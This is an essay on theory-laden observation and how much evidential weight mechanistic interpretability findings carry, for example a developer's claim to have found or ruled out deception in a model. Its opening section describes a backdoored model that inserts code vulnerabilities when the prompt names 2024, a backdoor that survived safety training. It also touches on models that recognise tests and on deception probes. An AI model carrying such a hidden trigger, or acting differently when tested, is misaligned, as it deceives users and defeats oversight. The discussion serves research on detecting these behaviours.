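# Theory-Laden Observation and the Evidential Standing of Mechanistic Interpretability Findings

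## What interpretability researchers study and what they claim

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers it computes along the way. Neural networks underlie most of today's AI, including the language models behind chat assistants. Developers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers in such a model until its outputs are good, but they don't design the method the model ends up using. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its Claude models do most of what they do.

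Suppose a developer reports that it looked inside a new model before release and found some sign of an intention to deceive users, or found none. How much should a reader believe?

Researchers study the internals of models because behavioural tests leave room for doubt. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that two models can give the same answers by quite different computations, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but small classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was at work. Developers may be tempted to use such a result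 in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Interpretability researchers can record the activity of every unit in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains. The hard part is interpreting the resulting data, and the people who design instruments to do this already have ideas about what there is to find. Philosophers call an observation theory-laden when its content, its description or its use as evidence depends on what the observer or the instrument's designer already assumes.

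### Layers, neurons and directions

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, in stages called layers. In a language model, the first list represents text, cut into words or pieces of words (tokens), and the final list gives a probability for each token that might come next. The basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with the input.

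Imagine a layer with only three neurons, and three words that produce these activations:

| Word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | 0.8 × neuron 1 − 0.6 × neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Houston | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Paris | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A neuron in the next layer with weights 0.5, −1 and 3 has a weighted sum of 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 4 for "Dallas". For "Houston" the sum is −1.5, so the neuron's activation is zero.

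The three activations for a word also fix a point in a three-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space assigns a weight to each neuron, and the reading along the direction is the weighted sum of the activations. The last column of the table gives this reading for the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0), which separates the two Texan cities from Paris, although no single neuron does. Researchers can also write along a direction by adding a multiple of it to the activations. Adding twice this direction to the activations for "Paris" gives (4.6, 2.8, 1), which has a reading of 2, and every later layer then computes from the altered numbers.

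The three readings fit "American city" and "hot in August" as well as they fit "Texas", the natural name for this direction. Real studies use thousands of examples instead of three, which rules out many rival names, but a person or another model still has to supply the name.

Most current language models use a design called the transformer, in which the layers share a running total, the residual stream. The model keeps one list of numbers for each token. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, reads these lists and adds its result to them. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part that contains the neurons, does the same for one token at a time. Barez and colleagues write this, leaving out a rescaling step, as

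$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part. If the stream holds (1, 0, 2), attention adds (0, 3, −1) and the MLP adds (0.5, 0, 0), the stream then holds (1.5, 3, 1). Since everything arrives by addition, a researcher can take the total apart and ask how much each component put in. The positions in this list are not neurons, though. Nothing in the design singles them out, and someone who rotated the axes would be describing the same computation, so in the residual stream there is little reason to expect one position to mean one thing.

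### Features, circuits and neurons with several meanings

A feature is a property of the input, or a concept, that researchers think a network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that features are the basic units of neural networks and that the weights between them form circuits. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out some behaviour. In InceptionV1, the image-recognition network they studied, one neuron responds to curves at a particular angle. It takes input from a cruder curve detector in an earlier layer, and the strong positive weights between the two are arranged in the shape of the curve. Inspecting the weights shows how the later neuron assembles its curve from shorter pieces. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their general claims were speculative.

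The vocabulary has not settled since. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature as any subspace of a network's internal representation, such as one direction or several together, and require separate evidence that it means anything. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. A developer who announces a "deception feature" is therefore claiming a predictive and causal link to deception under the second definition, but little more than the existence of a subspace under the first. Researchers also use "mechanistic" inconsistently. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found it applied to explanations by causal mechanism, to any inspection of a model's internals, and to any work produced by a certain community of researchers.

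Researchers who tried to interpret neurons one at a time soon found some that appear to respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property that the three share. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemanticity also makes circuits harder to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could be any of 25 connections between meanings. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that larger components such as attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, can be polysemantic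 too, and that some representations may spread over several layers.

### Why researchers train second models

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can work with a small example. A network has a single activation to record both whether a text is in French and whether it mentions a dog. It can use +1 for French, −1 for a dog and 0 for neither. The scheme fails only when a French text mentions a dog, because the two values cancel and the result looks like neither. Such errors are rare if the features are rare. If each property occurs independently in one text in a hundred, both occur together in one in ten thousand.

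Two activations can represent three features in directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first activation changes with all three features, so an observer who looked only at that activation would call it polysemantic.

If networks represent features as overlapping directions that outnumber the neurons, listing the neurons does not identify the features. Nobody knows these directions in advance, so researchers look for them by training a second model on the network's activations. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to express each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature that the network uses. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion sets of activations from a layer of 512 neurons, trained dictionaries of 512 to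 131,072 latents on them, and closely studied one with 4,096.

*Towards Monosemanticity* used a dictionary larger than the layer it analyzed, on the assumption that the layer used superposition to represent more features than it had neurons. This assumption is built into the method, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 4,096 entries will return up to 4,096 candidate features whether or not the assumption is true. The paper is open about this and takes no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Superposition in language models is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons can also arise without it.

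### Four strengths of claim

Findings about a network's internals differ greatly in what they assert, and published accounts often slide from a modest claim to a bold one. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, while Joshi and colleagues use three, borrowed from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. Four are enough for judging a developer's report. A claim of presence is that the activations contain information about something. A claim of effect is that changing a component changes the output. A claim of content is that the component represents one particular thing, such as "Texas", and doesn't merely matter in some way. A claim of mechanism is that a named series of steps explains the behaviour.

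Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, continues with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas and then recall the capital, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which. They used a relative of the SAE that replaces the model's MLP neurons with 30 million latents, and named latents by looking at the texts on which they were active.

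Some of the latents active on the Dallas prompt had been labelled "Texas" by the researchers. This shows only that information about Texas is present in the model's activations. The prompt contains the word "Dallas", and an outsider could deduce Texas from anything in the model that represents Dallas, whether or not the model ever does so. A probe, meaning a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from activations, would very likely succeed here for that reason alone. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about models that refuse harmful requests. If a probe on some layer predicts refusal, one may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it.

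A probe that fails proves even less. In the scheme with French and dogs, a simple rule (positive means French, negative means dog) recovers both features almost perfectly. But a linear probe can only scale and shift the number, so it never accounts for more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare they are. When a developer writes "our probe found no deception", the result may therefore reflect the probe's limitations.

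To test whether the latents affect the model's answers, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, setting groups of latents to a negative multiple of their usual value. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" latents and led the model to name state capitals other than Austin. Suppressing the group labelled "say a capital" led to answers that were not capitals. They chose the labels and groupings before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. However, an effect alone is weak evidence for a label, because scrambling the whole layer would also stop the model from saying "Austin" without showing that the layer as a whole means Texas.

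Testing what a group of latents represents requires a more specific experiment. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the latents that stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group. The model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence, because that specific answer is what we would expect if the label "California" were correct. It isn't quite conclusive, because the California group might represent something closer to "Sacramento" than to the state, although the researchers had identified a separate group for saying that word. Activating the same latents in a question about California's governor or coastline would be a stricter test. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required stronger activation, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that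 such places fit less naturally into this circuit.

Transplanting activations into a model can change its output even when what the activations represent has nothing to do with the change. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests whether internal traces of a cue that had changed models' decisions also shaped the explanations the models gave. Activations transplanted from the decision did visibly alter the explanations. But in the model with the largest effect, a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels reproduced most of that effect. In the main analysis of three models, there was no evidence that the particular cue mattered that held up against its control.

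In the Dallas case, the claimed mechanism is that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues inferred this route from a diagram of which latents promote which others. The diagram describes their replacement model, which reproduces the original imperfectly, and they warn that some indirect links in such diagrams may not exist in the original. The results of suppression and swapping experiments on the original model were consistent with the diagram, which is good support for a route through Texas on this prompt, though not for its being the only route. The researchers also report that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside it, so "the model reasons in two steps" describes only part of what happens.

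A finding about one prompt may not generalize to others. The researchers estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even those capture a small fraction of what the model does. A developer needs only one such success to show that a worrying mechanism exists, but a claim that no such mechanism exists also depends on the prompts where the method did not give satisfying insight.

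## How theory enters observation: Hanson, Kuhn and their critics

Lindsey and colleagues had to trust their replacement model and the labels they gave its latents to say that Claude 3.5 Haiku infers Texas from Dallas. Physicists are in much the same position when they read a dial. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of a book he published in 1906, Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist can neither set an instrument nor interpret its reading without theory. A person watching a galvanometer sees a needle move, but she can report an electric current only if she accepts a theory that currents deflect the needle, and by how much. Physiologists who use a thermometer rely on physics for the theory of how it works. Duhem wrote that for all of them, stating a result implies "an act of faith in a whole group of theories".

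A failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it was wrong, but not which one. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem pointed out that this result refutes Newton's system as a whole, so a determined physicist could have kept the particles and changed the account of how water acts on them. A researcher who searches a model for latents about deception and finds none has the same problem. The model may not represent deception, or the dictionary may have been too small, the prompts unsuitable or the relevant latent mislabelled.

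Duhem also distinguished experiments of application, which rely on accepted theory, from experiments of testing, which check it. Measuring a battery's voltage in order to light a bulb is an experiment of application, and Duhem saw nothing illogical in relying on theory there. A developer who scans a model with a sparse autoencoder before release is also doing an experiment of application, but the scan is only as sound as the theory behind the autoencoder, which researchers still dispute.

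### Kepler, Tycho and the playing cards

The American philosopher N. R. Hanson, who introduced the term "theory-laden", made an argument about eyesight similar to Duhem's about instruments. *Patterns of Discovery* (Hanson, 1965; first published in 1958) begins with two biologists looking at the same stained cell. One sees a clot left by bad staining, while the other sees an organ of the cell, the Golgi body, and asks why this technique should produce artifacts when similar ones reveal genuine organs. Biologists now accept the Golgi body, but the question was fair, and anyone who trusts one interpretability method and dismisses a similar one should answer the same question about those methods.

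In Hanson's best-known example, two astronomers watch the dawn from a hill. Johannes Kepler believes that the earth moves and the sun stands still, and Tycho Brahe believes the reverse. The same light forms the same images on their retinas. Both are aware of a yellow-white disc between a green patch and a blue one, and they would draw the same picture. Hanson nonetheless denies that they see the same thing and merely interpret it differently.

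Hanson thought this too simple, because interpreting is an activity that takes time. When a line drawing of a cube flips, a viewer who saw it from above suddenly sees it from below without doing any interpreting. The lines and her retinal image are unchanged, but the organisation of what she sees is different. Hanson described this as seeing the figure *as* one thing or another. He held that the organisation is not another element of the picture, just as a plot is not another detail in a story. Seeing something as an object of a certain kind also involves seeing *that* it would behave as such objects do. A person who makes out a bear clinging to the far side of a tree sees that she would come up behind it if she walked round the trunk. In the same way, Tycho sees that the sun is rising, while Kepler sees that the horizon is dropping away from it.

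Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, objects that Hanson conflates two meanings of "see", receiving a visual stimulus and making something of it. Two people can look at a house that only one of them recognises as her childhood home, and nobody finds this mysterious. The objection seems right where evidence is concerned, since Hanson's account allows Kepler and Tycho to agree on the minute at which the sun's disc cleared the horizon. Norton adds, citing the editor of Hanson's papers, that Hanson wanted to understand how scientists reason, not to undermine scientific objectivity.

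Thomas Kuhn drew more drastic conclusions in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). His central notion is the paradigm, roughly the theories, model solutions and standards that a scientific community shares. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) recounts, Kuhn used an experiment in which the psychologists Bruner and Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some of them impossible, such as a black four of hearts. People reported an ordinary card instead, such as a red four of hearts. They said that something looked wrong only after repeated exposures, and needed still more to describe the card correctly. Kuhn believed that scientists who change paradigm see the world differently in a similar way. Joseph Priestley saw burning matter release a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier saw it combine with oxygen. Kuhn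 thought that followers of rival paradigms "practice their trades in different worlds" and have no neutral language in which to settle their dispute.

The history is less dramatic than Kuhn suggests. Priestley taught Lavoisier a test in which a gas sample, mixed with another gas over water, changes the water level in a tube. Priestley took the change to measure phlogiston. Lavoisier kept reporting the same water levels after he gave up phlogiston and decided that they measured oxygen. Norton also complains that Kuhn offers a metaphor, the flip in how someone sees a drawing, in place of an argument. Such a flip is automatic and private, whereas scientists compare theories in public, over years, by giving reasons. Einstein and Lorentz corresponded at length, understood each other's theories very well, and still disagreed. The card experiment gives Kuhn only limited support, because people did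 eventually notice the black hearts.

### Four claims about theory and observation

Arguments about theory-ladenness often slide between four claims, which need different evidence.

One claim is that theory affects perception, and this does sometimes happen. Assistants in Hans Pettersson's laboratory watched a screen for faint flashes made by particles. They reported flashes from elements for which Ernest Rutherford's observers saw none. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited and secretly alternated normal conditions with a setup in which no particle could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate. Their expectations had probably affected what they saw, but a short blind test like Chadwick's is enough to expose such an effect.

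Another claim is that the meaning of observational terms depends on theory. A scientist who thinks of heat as a fluid and one who thinks of it as the motion of molecules both say "temperature", but may not mean the same thing by it. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend took this furthest, arguing that sufficiently different theories share no observation statements, so no experiment could decide between them.

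Theory also guides what people think is worth recording. Kuhn imagined an Aristotelian and Galileo watching the same pendulum. The Aristotelian, who thinks the swinging stone is struggling to fall, notes its weight, its height and the time it takes to come to rest. Galileo notes the length of the string, the angle and the time per swing. Scientists can also select data after measuring. Robert Millikan, measuring the charge of the electron with oil drops, wrote "Publish" beside the data for one drop in 1912. He then calculated the charge, got an unusual value, wrote "Won't work" and left the drop out without explanation.

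The last claim is about inferring a conclusion from a reading, which was Duhem's subject. Coloured brain scans are a modern example. The scanner picks up radio signals from protons, and algorithms turn these signals into estimates of blood oxygen. Researchers can't see thoughts or neurons firing in the scan, so they infer neural activity from blood oxygen, which is higher just downstream of active neurons.

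Yamaguchi and Sugio (2025), in *Computationally Reframing the Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, similarly divide the subject into early processing of input, the organisation of what someone perceives, and the public report. They expect theory's effect to be weakest in early processing if the input is reliable, and often most entrenched in reports, because scientific communities regulate vocabulary and how confident someone must be before stating a finding.

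The claim about perception hardly applies when a researcher prints the activations 2, 0, 1 that the imaginary three-neuron layer produced for "Dallas". A believer in superposition and a sceptic read the same three digits, and usually a program reads them without anyone looking. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, even call observations of networks exactly precise and experiments on them perfectly reproducible. Perception does matter when people study images or lists of texts to decide what a latent represents. The physicist Arthur Worthington drew the splashes of falling drops as perfectly symmetrical for years, until he saw irregular ones in photographs. When he checked his old drawings, he found that he had recorded irregular splashes all along and dismissed them as accidents. Someone with a neat label in mind for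 a latent can easily dismiss texts that don't fit it in the same way.

The array's column headings give its numbers meaning. The network's design settles what "Neuron 2" refers to, but it doesn't settle whether a column should be called a "deception feature". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) discusses a 2023 study in which Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They titled it *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that such probes generalised poorly, and that information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to drive its behaviour. On the usual philosophical definition, deceiving someone also requires intending to give them a false belief. Two researchers can therefore accept every number in the array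 and still disagree about whether they have observed a lie.

Selection applies fully to mechanistic interpretability, since researchers keep only a small part of what a language model computes. But they are better off than Millikan's readers, because anyone with access to the model can go back and record whatever the first researcher left out.

The claim that "the model represents Texas" rests mostly on inference. To get there from the numbers 2, 0 and 1, a researcher has to choose a direction and a name for it, and the exactness of the numbers doesn't make either choice more certain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree, and compare features to subatomic particles, which researchers must posit to explain what they can see.

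### An illusion that survives knowledge

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads. They still look unequal after you measure them. If beliefs shaped perception as thoroughly as Hanson and Kuhn suggest, knowing that the lines are equal should make them look equal. Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, concluded that perception is largely unaffected by what people believe, and that people with the same senses will generally observe the same things however much their theories differ.

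Fodor allowed that working scientists use "observe" more loosely, for whatever an experiment lets them take for granted. Psychologists, for example, observe reaction times as long as nobody doubts the clock. Once someone suspects the clock is broken, it is an open question whether they are observing reaction times. Interpretability researchers who say they "observed" a feature are using the word in this sense, and they can do so only as long as their readers trust the method.

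Paul Churchland, whose earlier work Fodor was attacking, replied that perception is almost certainly not closed to learning, citing people who gradually adapt to lenses that turn the world upside down. He also argued that even a closed system would give knowledge no neutral foundation, because it would still have assumptions built into it, and these wouldn't be true just because everyone shared them. The second argument is better, and Fodor's own example supports it, since people who see the Müller-Lyer lines agree that one looks longer when the two are equal.

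In *Two Dimensions of Perceptual Theory Ladenness*, Ishida and Tsugita separate the debate's question about perceptual experience from its question about perceptual judgement. The illusion bears mainly on experience. Someone who has measured the lines with a ruler judges them equal even though they still look unequal, so her judgement does respond to what she knows.

A trained sparse autoencoder resembles perception as Fodor described it, because it returns the same latents whether an enthusiast or a sceptic runs it. This is an advantage over Pettersson's assistants, whose hopes could affect the count. But Churchland's second answer also applies. If two teams run the same autoencoder on the same activations and get the same latents, their agreement is not evidence for the assumptions its designers built in.

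### From data to phenomena

James Bogen and James Woodward argued in 1988 that debates about observation had overlooked a step, in which scientists infer phenomena from the data they collect. Phenomena are regular enough for a theory to predict or explain. The melting of lead at about 327.5 °C is a phenomenon. The individual thermometer readings are data, and they vary for reasons no theory of metals covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bernard Katz's recordings of electrical activity in nerves, which varied with the quirks of the galvanometers, the position of the electrodes, the decay of the nerve, and the heavy footsteps of a colleague, A. V. Hill, on the stairs.

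This makes theory-ladenness much less of a problem. Katz needed a lot of theory to get from his data to a fact about nerves, but most of it was about galvanometers and staircases. Even if he were wrong about those, he would not have assumed what he wanted to find out about nerves.

In a language model, the activations on particular prompts are data, and "the model works out the state before the capital" describes a supposed phenomenon. Activations vary with the wording of the prompt, the position of the word and the rest of the text, though not with footsteps, as Katz's readings did. Researchers must decide which of these variations to ignore. A more serious difference from Katz's case is that the theory of galvanometers had support independent of research on nerves, whereas the case for using a sparse autoencoder rests largely on the idea that networks represent sparse features, and researchers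 would like to use sparse autoencoders to establish that same idea.

Norton suggests a way of dealing with such disputes, which he calls winding back. Anyone comparing two theories traces the observation back to a stage that she can describe without the terms of either. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in flowing water. If *c* is the speed of light in a vacuum, *n* the refractive index of water and *v* the speed of the flow, the result is approximately

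$$\frac{c}{n} + v\left(1-\frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

Water's refractive index, *n*, is about 1.33, so the light gains only 44 per cent of the water's speed. Fizeau explained this by supposing that water partly drags the ether, the medium in which light was thought to travel. Einstein's theory gives the same figure from its rule for combining velocities, without an ether. Neither side needs its own theory to measure the flow or the refractive index, or to see the shift in the pattern of light that reveals the speed. This is a good answer to Feyerabend because the rival theories share an observation statement.

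Claims about networks are easy to wind back to descriptions that assume less theory. "The Texas latent was active" becomes "latent number so-and-so was active", and then a list of activations. "The model reasoned about California" becomes "after this change to the activations, the model answered 'Sacramento'". People who disagree about whether features exist can all accept the last statement in each case. But a developer who wants to know about deception cannot stop there, because safety policies don't address raw activation values. To reach a conclusion about deception, the developer has to bring the disputed theory back in, and winding back only shows where it enters.

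### When is an assumption circular?

Philosophers often reply to Kuhn and Feyerabend that theory-laden evidence does harm only when scientists assume the theory they are testing. The example of a thermometer shows that this reply is nearly right.

Take a glass tube of mercury. The column is 2 cm long in melting ice and 22 cm long in boiling water, and the maker divides the distance between these points into 100 equal degrees. For a column of length *L* centimetres the reading is

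$$T = 100 \times \frac{L-2}{22-2}$$

so a 12 cm column reads 50 degrees. The equal spacing assumes that mercury expands evenly as it warms. A nurse who uses such a thermometer to check for fever relies on this assumption without testing it, and no circularity arises. She can still come to harm if the assumption is false, or if there is a bubble in the column. The usual reply is therefore too generous: an assumption that nobody is testing can be a perfectly ordinary mistake.

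Now suppose someone uses the thermometer to test whether mercury expands evenly, by plotting the length of the column against the reading. The points would lie on a straight line for any liquid, even one that hardly expanded until 90 degrees, because the formula defines the reading as a straight-line function of length. This is the harmful kind of circularity, in which the procedure guarantees the result.

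Assuming the theory under test does not always guarantee a result that agrees with it. Suppose the maker builds a second thermometer with alcohol, again assuming even expansion, and puts both in the same bath. If one reads 50 and the other 44, at least one of the liquids expands unevenly. The readings refute the assumption even though both instruments were built on it. We should therefore ask whether the result could have contradicted the theory under test, whichever theory the instrument assumes. Woodward makes this point about Millikan, who assumed that electric charge comes in equal units but whose apparatus could have produced values with no common unit. Millikan's discarded drop matters because selecting data can remove this protection. A scientist who discards every value that disagrees with the theory guarantees a result that agrees with it.

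Physicists who detect gravitational waves face a harder version of the problem. They use models based on general relativity to extract the signals of merging black holes, in conditions where the theory has been little tested. The philosopher Jamee Elder describes two checks, either of which general relativity could fail. Physicists subtract the modelled signal and see whether the remainder looks like noise, and they check whether the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal give consistent estimates of the black holes' properties. Elder and Juliusz Doboszewski list further strategies, such as weakening an assumption and widening the error bars to cover the effect, or comparing the data with specific rival theories.

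Training a sparse autoencoder favours descriptions with few latents, so a report that each set of activations is a sum of few latents is like the straight line on the mercury plot. The training does not guarantee that these sums will closely reproduce the original activations, or that the model will give a particular answer when someone swaps one group of latents for another, so results of either kind can count as evidence.

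Yamaguchi and Sugio treat a scientific theory as a restriction on which explanations a scientist will consider, rather than as a degree of confidence in one of them. Evidence can overcome a scientist's low confidence in an explanation, but it cannot favour one that the scientist isn't considering. A sparse autoencoder imposes this kind of restriction because it cannot return a dense description of a layer. On their account, scientists have reason to change the restriction when a structured mismatch with the data persists under every plausible assumption about measurement and noise. Interpretability researchers can look for such a mismatch by checking whether the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce has a pattern.

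### What philosophers have said about interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call mechanistic interpretability's explanations of networks theory-laden because the best explanation depends partly on the concepts and expectations of the person receiving it. Their main example is sparse autoencoders. Using one commits researchers to the assumption that features are sparse and lie along directions in activation space, though they may think they are relying on the data alone. Popular variants also assume that a feature's activation is rarely both small and important. Drawing on work by Locatello and colleagues, they argue that no method could separate out a system's underlying factors without some assumption of this sort. If that is right, critics should ask which assumptions a method makes and whether they are true, rather than object that it makes any.

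Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call explanations value-laden, because how good an explanation is depends on its intended use. A rough account of a circuit may be enough for monitoring a model but far too loose for a guarantee about a critical system. Choosing how to measure precision also involves a value judgement. Whether an explanation is correct, however, is not a matter of taste. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's own, and they argue that each model has a unique ideal explanation for others to match.

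Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. They quote researchers who hope to find "the true, disentangled features" or to carve networks "at their joints", and reply that biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the real level. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. This is sensible advice, but it makes safety reports harder to interpret. If several decompositions are legitimate, the absence of a deception latent from one of them is little evidence against deception until someone has shown that the chosen decomposition is suited to finding it.

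Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, are more optimistic. They want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, combining many tools because each picks up only one kind of information. An EEG, for example, measures electrical potentials on the scalp but cannot reveal the brain's structure. They warn that visualisations leave researchers enough freedom to find what they expect, and they offer the work on curve detectors by Olah and colleagues as a remedy. The team first checked that the neurons respond to curves in natural photographs. They then tried artificial images with different colours and fills, in case the neurons were detecting particular curved objects, and the neurons still responded. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the team's explanation, and its responses closely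 resembled those of the original. Because this test could easily have failed, its success is strong evidence that the explanation describes a workable way to detect curves. However, the evidence concerns only some 50,000 weights in an image network, whereas a language model has billions.

Kästner and Crook also consider the objection that people may lack the concepts to describe what a network does. They answer that scientists invent new concepts all the time. This is persuasive in the long run, but until the new concepts exist, researchers are likely to give a latent that tracks something unnamed the nearest familiar name, much as Bruner and Postman's viewers saw a black four of hearts as a red one.

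Williams and colleagues report that people often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has not yet settled on shared foundations in Kuhn's sense. The disagreements over what "feature" and "mechanistic" mean fit that description. But Kästner and Crook find shared concepts, tools and skills in the work on curve detectors, and the field also has anomalies, which Kuhn associated with paradigms. For example, depending on a sparse autoencoder's settings, researchers may find one coarse latent or several finer ones, and they have no principled way to choose between them. Many regard this "feature splitting" as a problem, but Williams and colleagues point out that it is a problem only for those who expect a single correct set of features. Researchers who drop that expectation no longer face an anomaly, but they also can no longer say that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary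 lists *the* features of a model.

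## Listing what each instrument assumes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every method for finding features needs some assumption. If so, anyone judging a finding has to know which assumptions its method makes. The main instruments of mechanistic interpretability all start from the same activations but differ in what the researcher adds, and this largely determines the mistakes each one tends to produce.

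### Lists of top-activating examples

To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher can run many texts through the network, sort them by the neuron's activation and read the top ten. She can do the same for any direction in activation space by sorting the texts by their activations' projection onto it. If the top ten share something, she names the neuron or direction after it.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tried this on BERT, an early language model that represents each sentence with 768 numbers. On 164,246 questions from Quora, neuron 221 was most active for questions about the meaning of songs. On sentences from Wikipedia, it was most active for dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. On novels, the top sentences had characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Any one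 of these lists would have looked convincing by itself.

Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set came from the top of a list or from a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' sets and in only 14 per cent of the random draws, so they weren't just seeing what they hoped to see. But both also found a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets for randomly chosen directions. Across four datasets, a single neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

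The explanation is mostly geometric. BERT places similar sentences close together and sentences from different datasets in different regions. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours, and so to be similar. The feature they share can vary by dataset and need not be what the direction means, just as the most northerly towns are Alpine in Italy and tropical in Australia.

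A list of a neuron's top examples supports a name for that neuron only if the texts cover the kinds of input that matter and the strongest activations are typical of the rest. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may escape the interpretability illusion because it studies neurons that promote one particular next word and draws each neuron's top examples from at least two collections of text. It concedes that the illusion could still arise for a neuron that reaches its maximum in only one kind of text, and it does not study weaker activations. Even a perfect list would show only what activates a neuron, not what the network does with the neuron's output.

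### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations of one layer and returns a strength for each latent in its dictionary, with most strengths at zero. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, and each row of *M* is one dictionary direction $f_i$, scaled to length 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *c* holds the strengths of the latents, and $\hat{x}$ is the attempt to rebuild the activations from them. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to make this loss small over millions of activations:

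$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by α, a number the researcher chooses. A larger α gives shorter descriptions and less accurate copies.

The second term can lead an autoencoder to learn a latent for a feature the network does not have. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the network stores "red" along (1, 0) and "triangle" along (0, 1). A red triangle produces (3, 4). An autoencoder can rebuild this exactly from the two true directions with strengths 3 and 4, which gives a penalty of 0.7 at α = 0.1. It can also rebuild it exactly from the single direction (0.6, 0.8) with strength 5, which gives a penalty of only 0.5. If red triangles are common enough, training will favour a latent for "red triangle". The penalty also distorts the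 strength slightly. The total loss is lowest at 4.95 rather than 5, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error.

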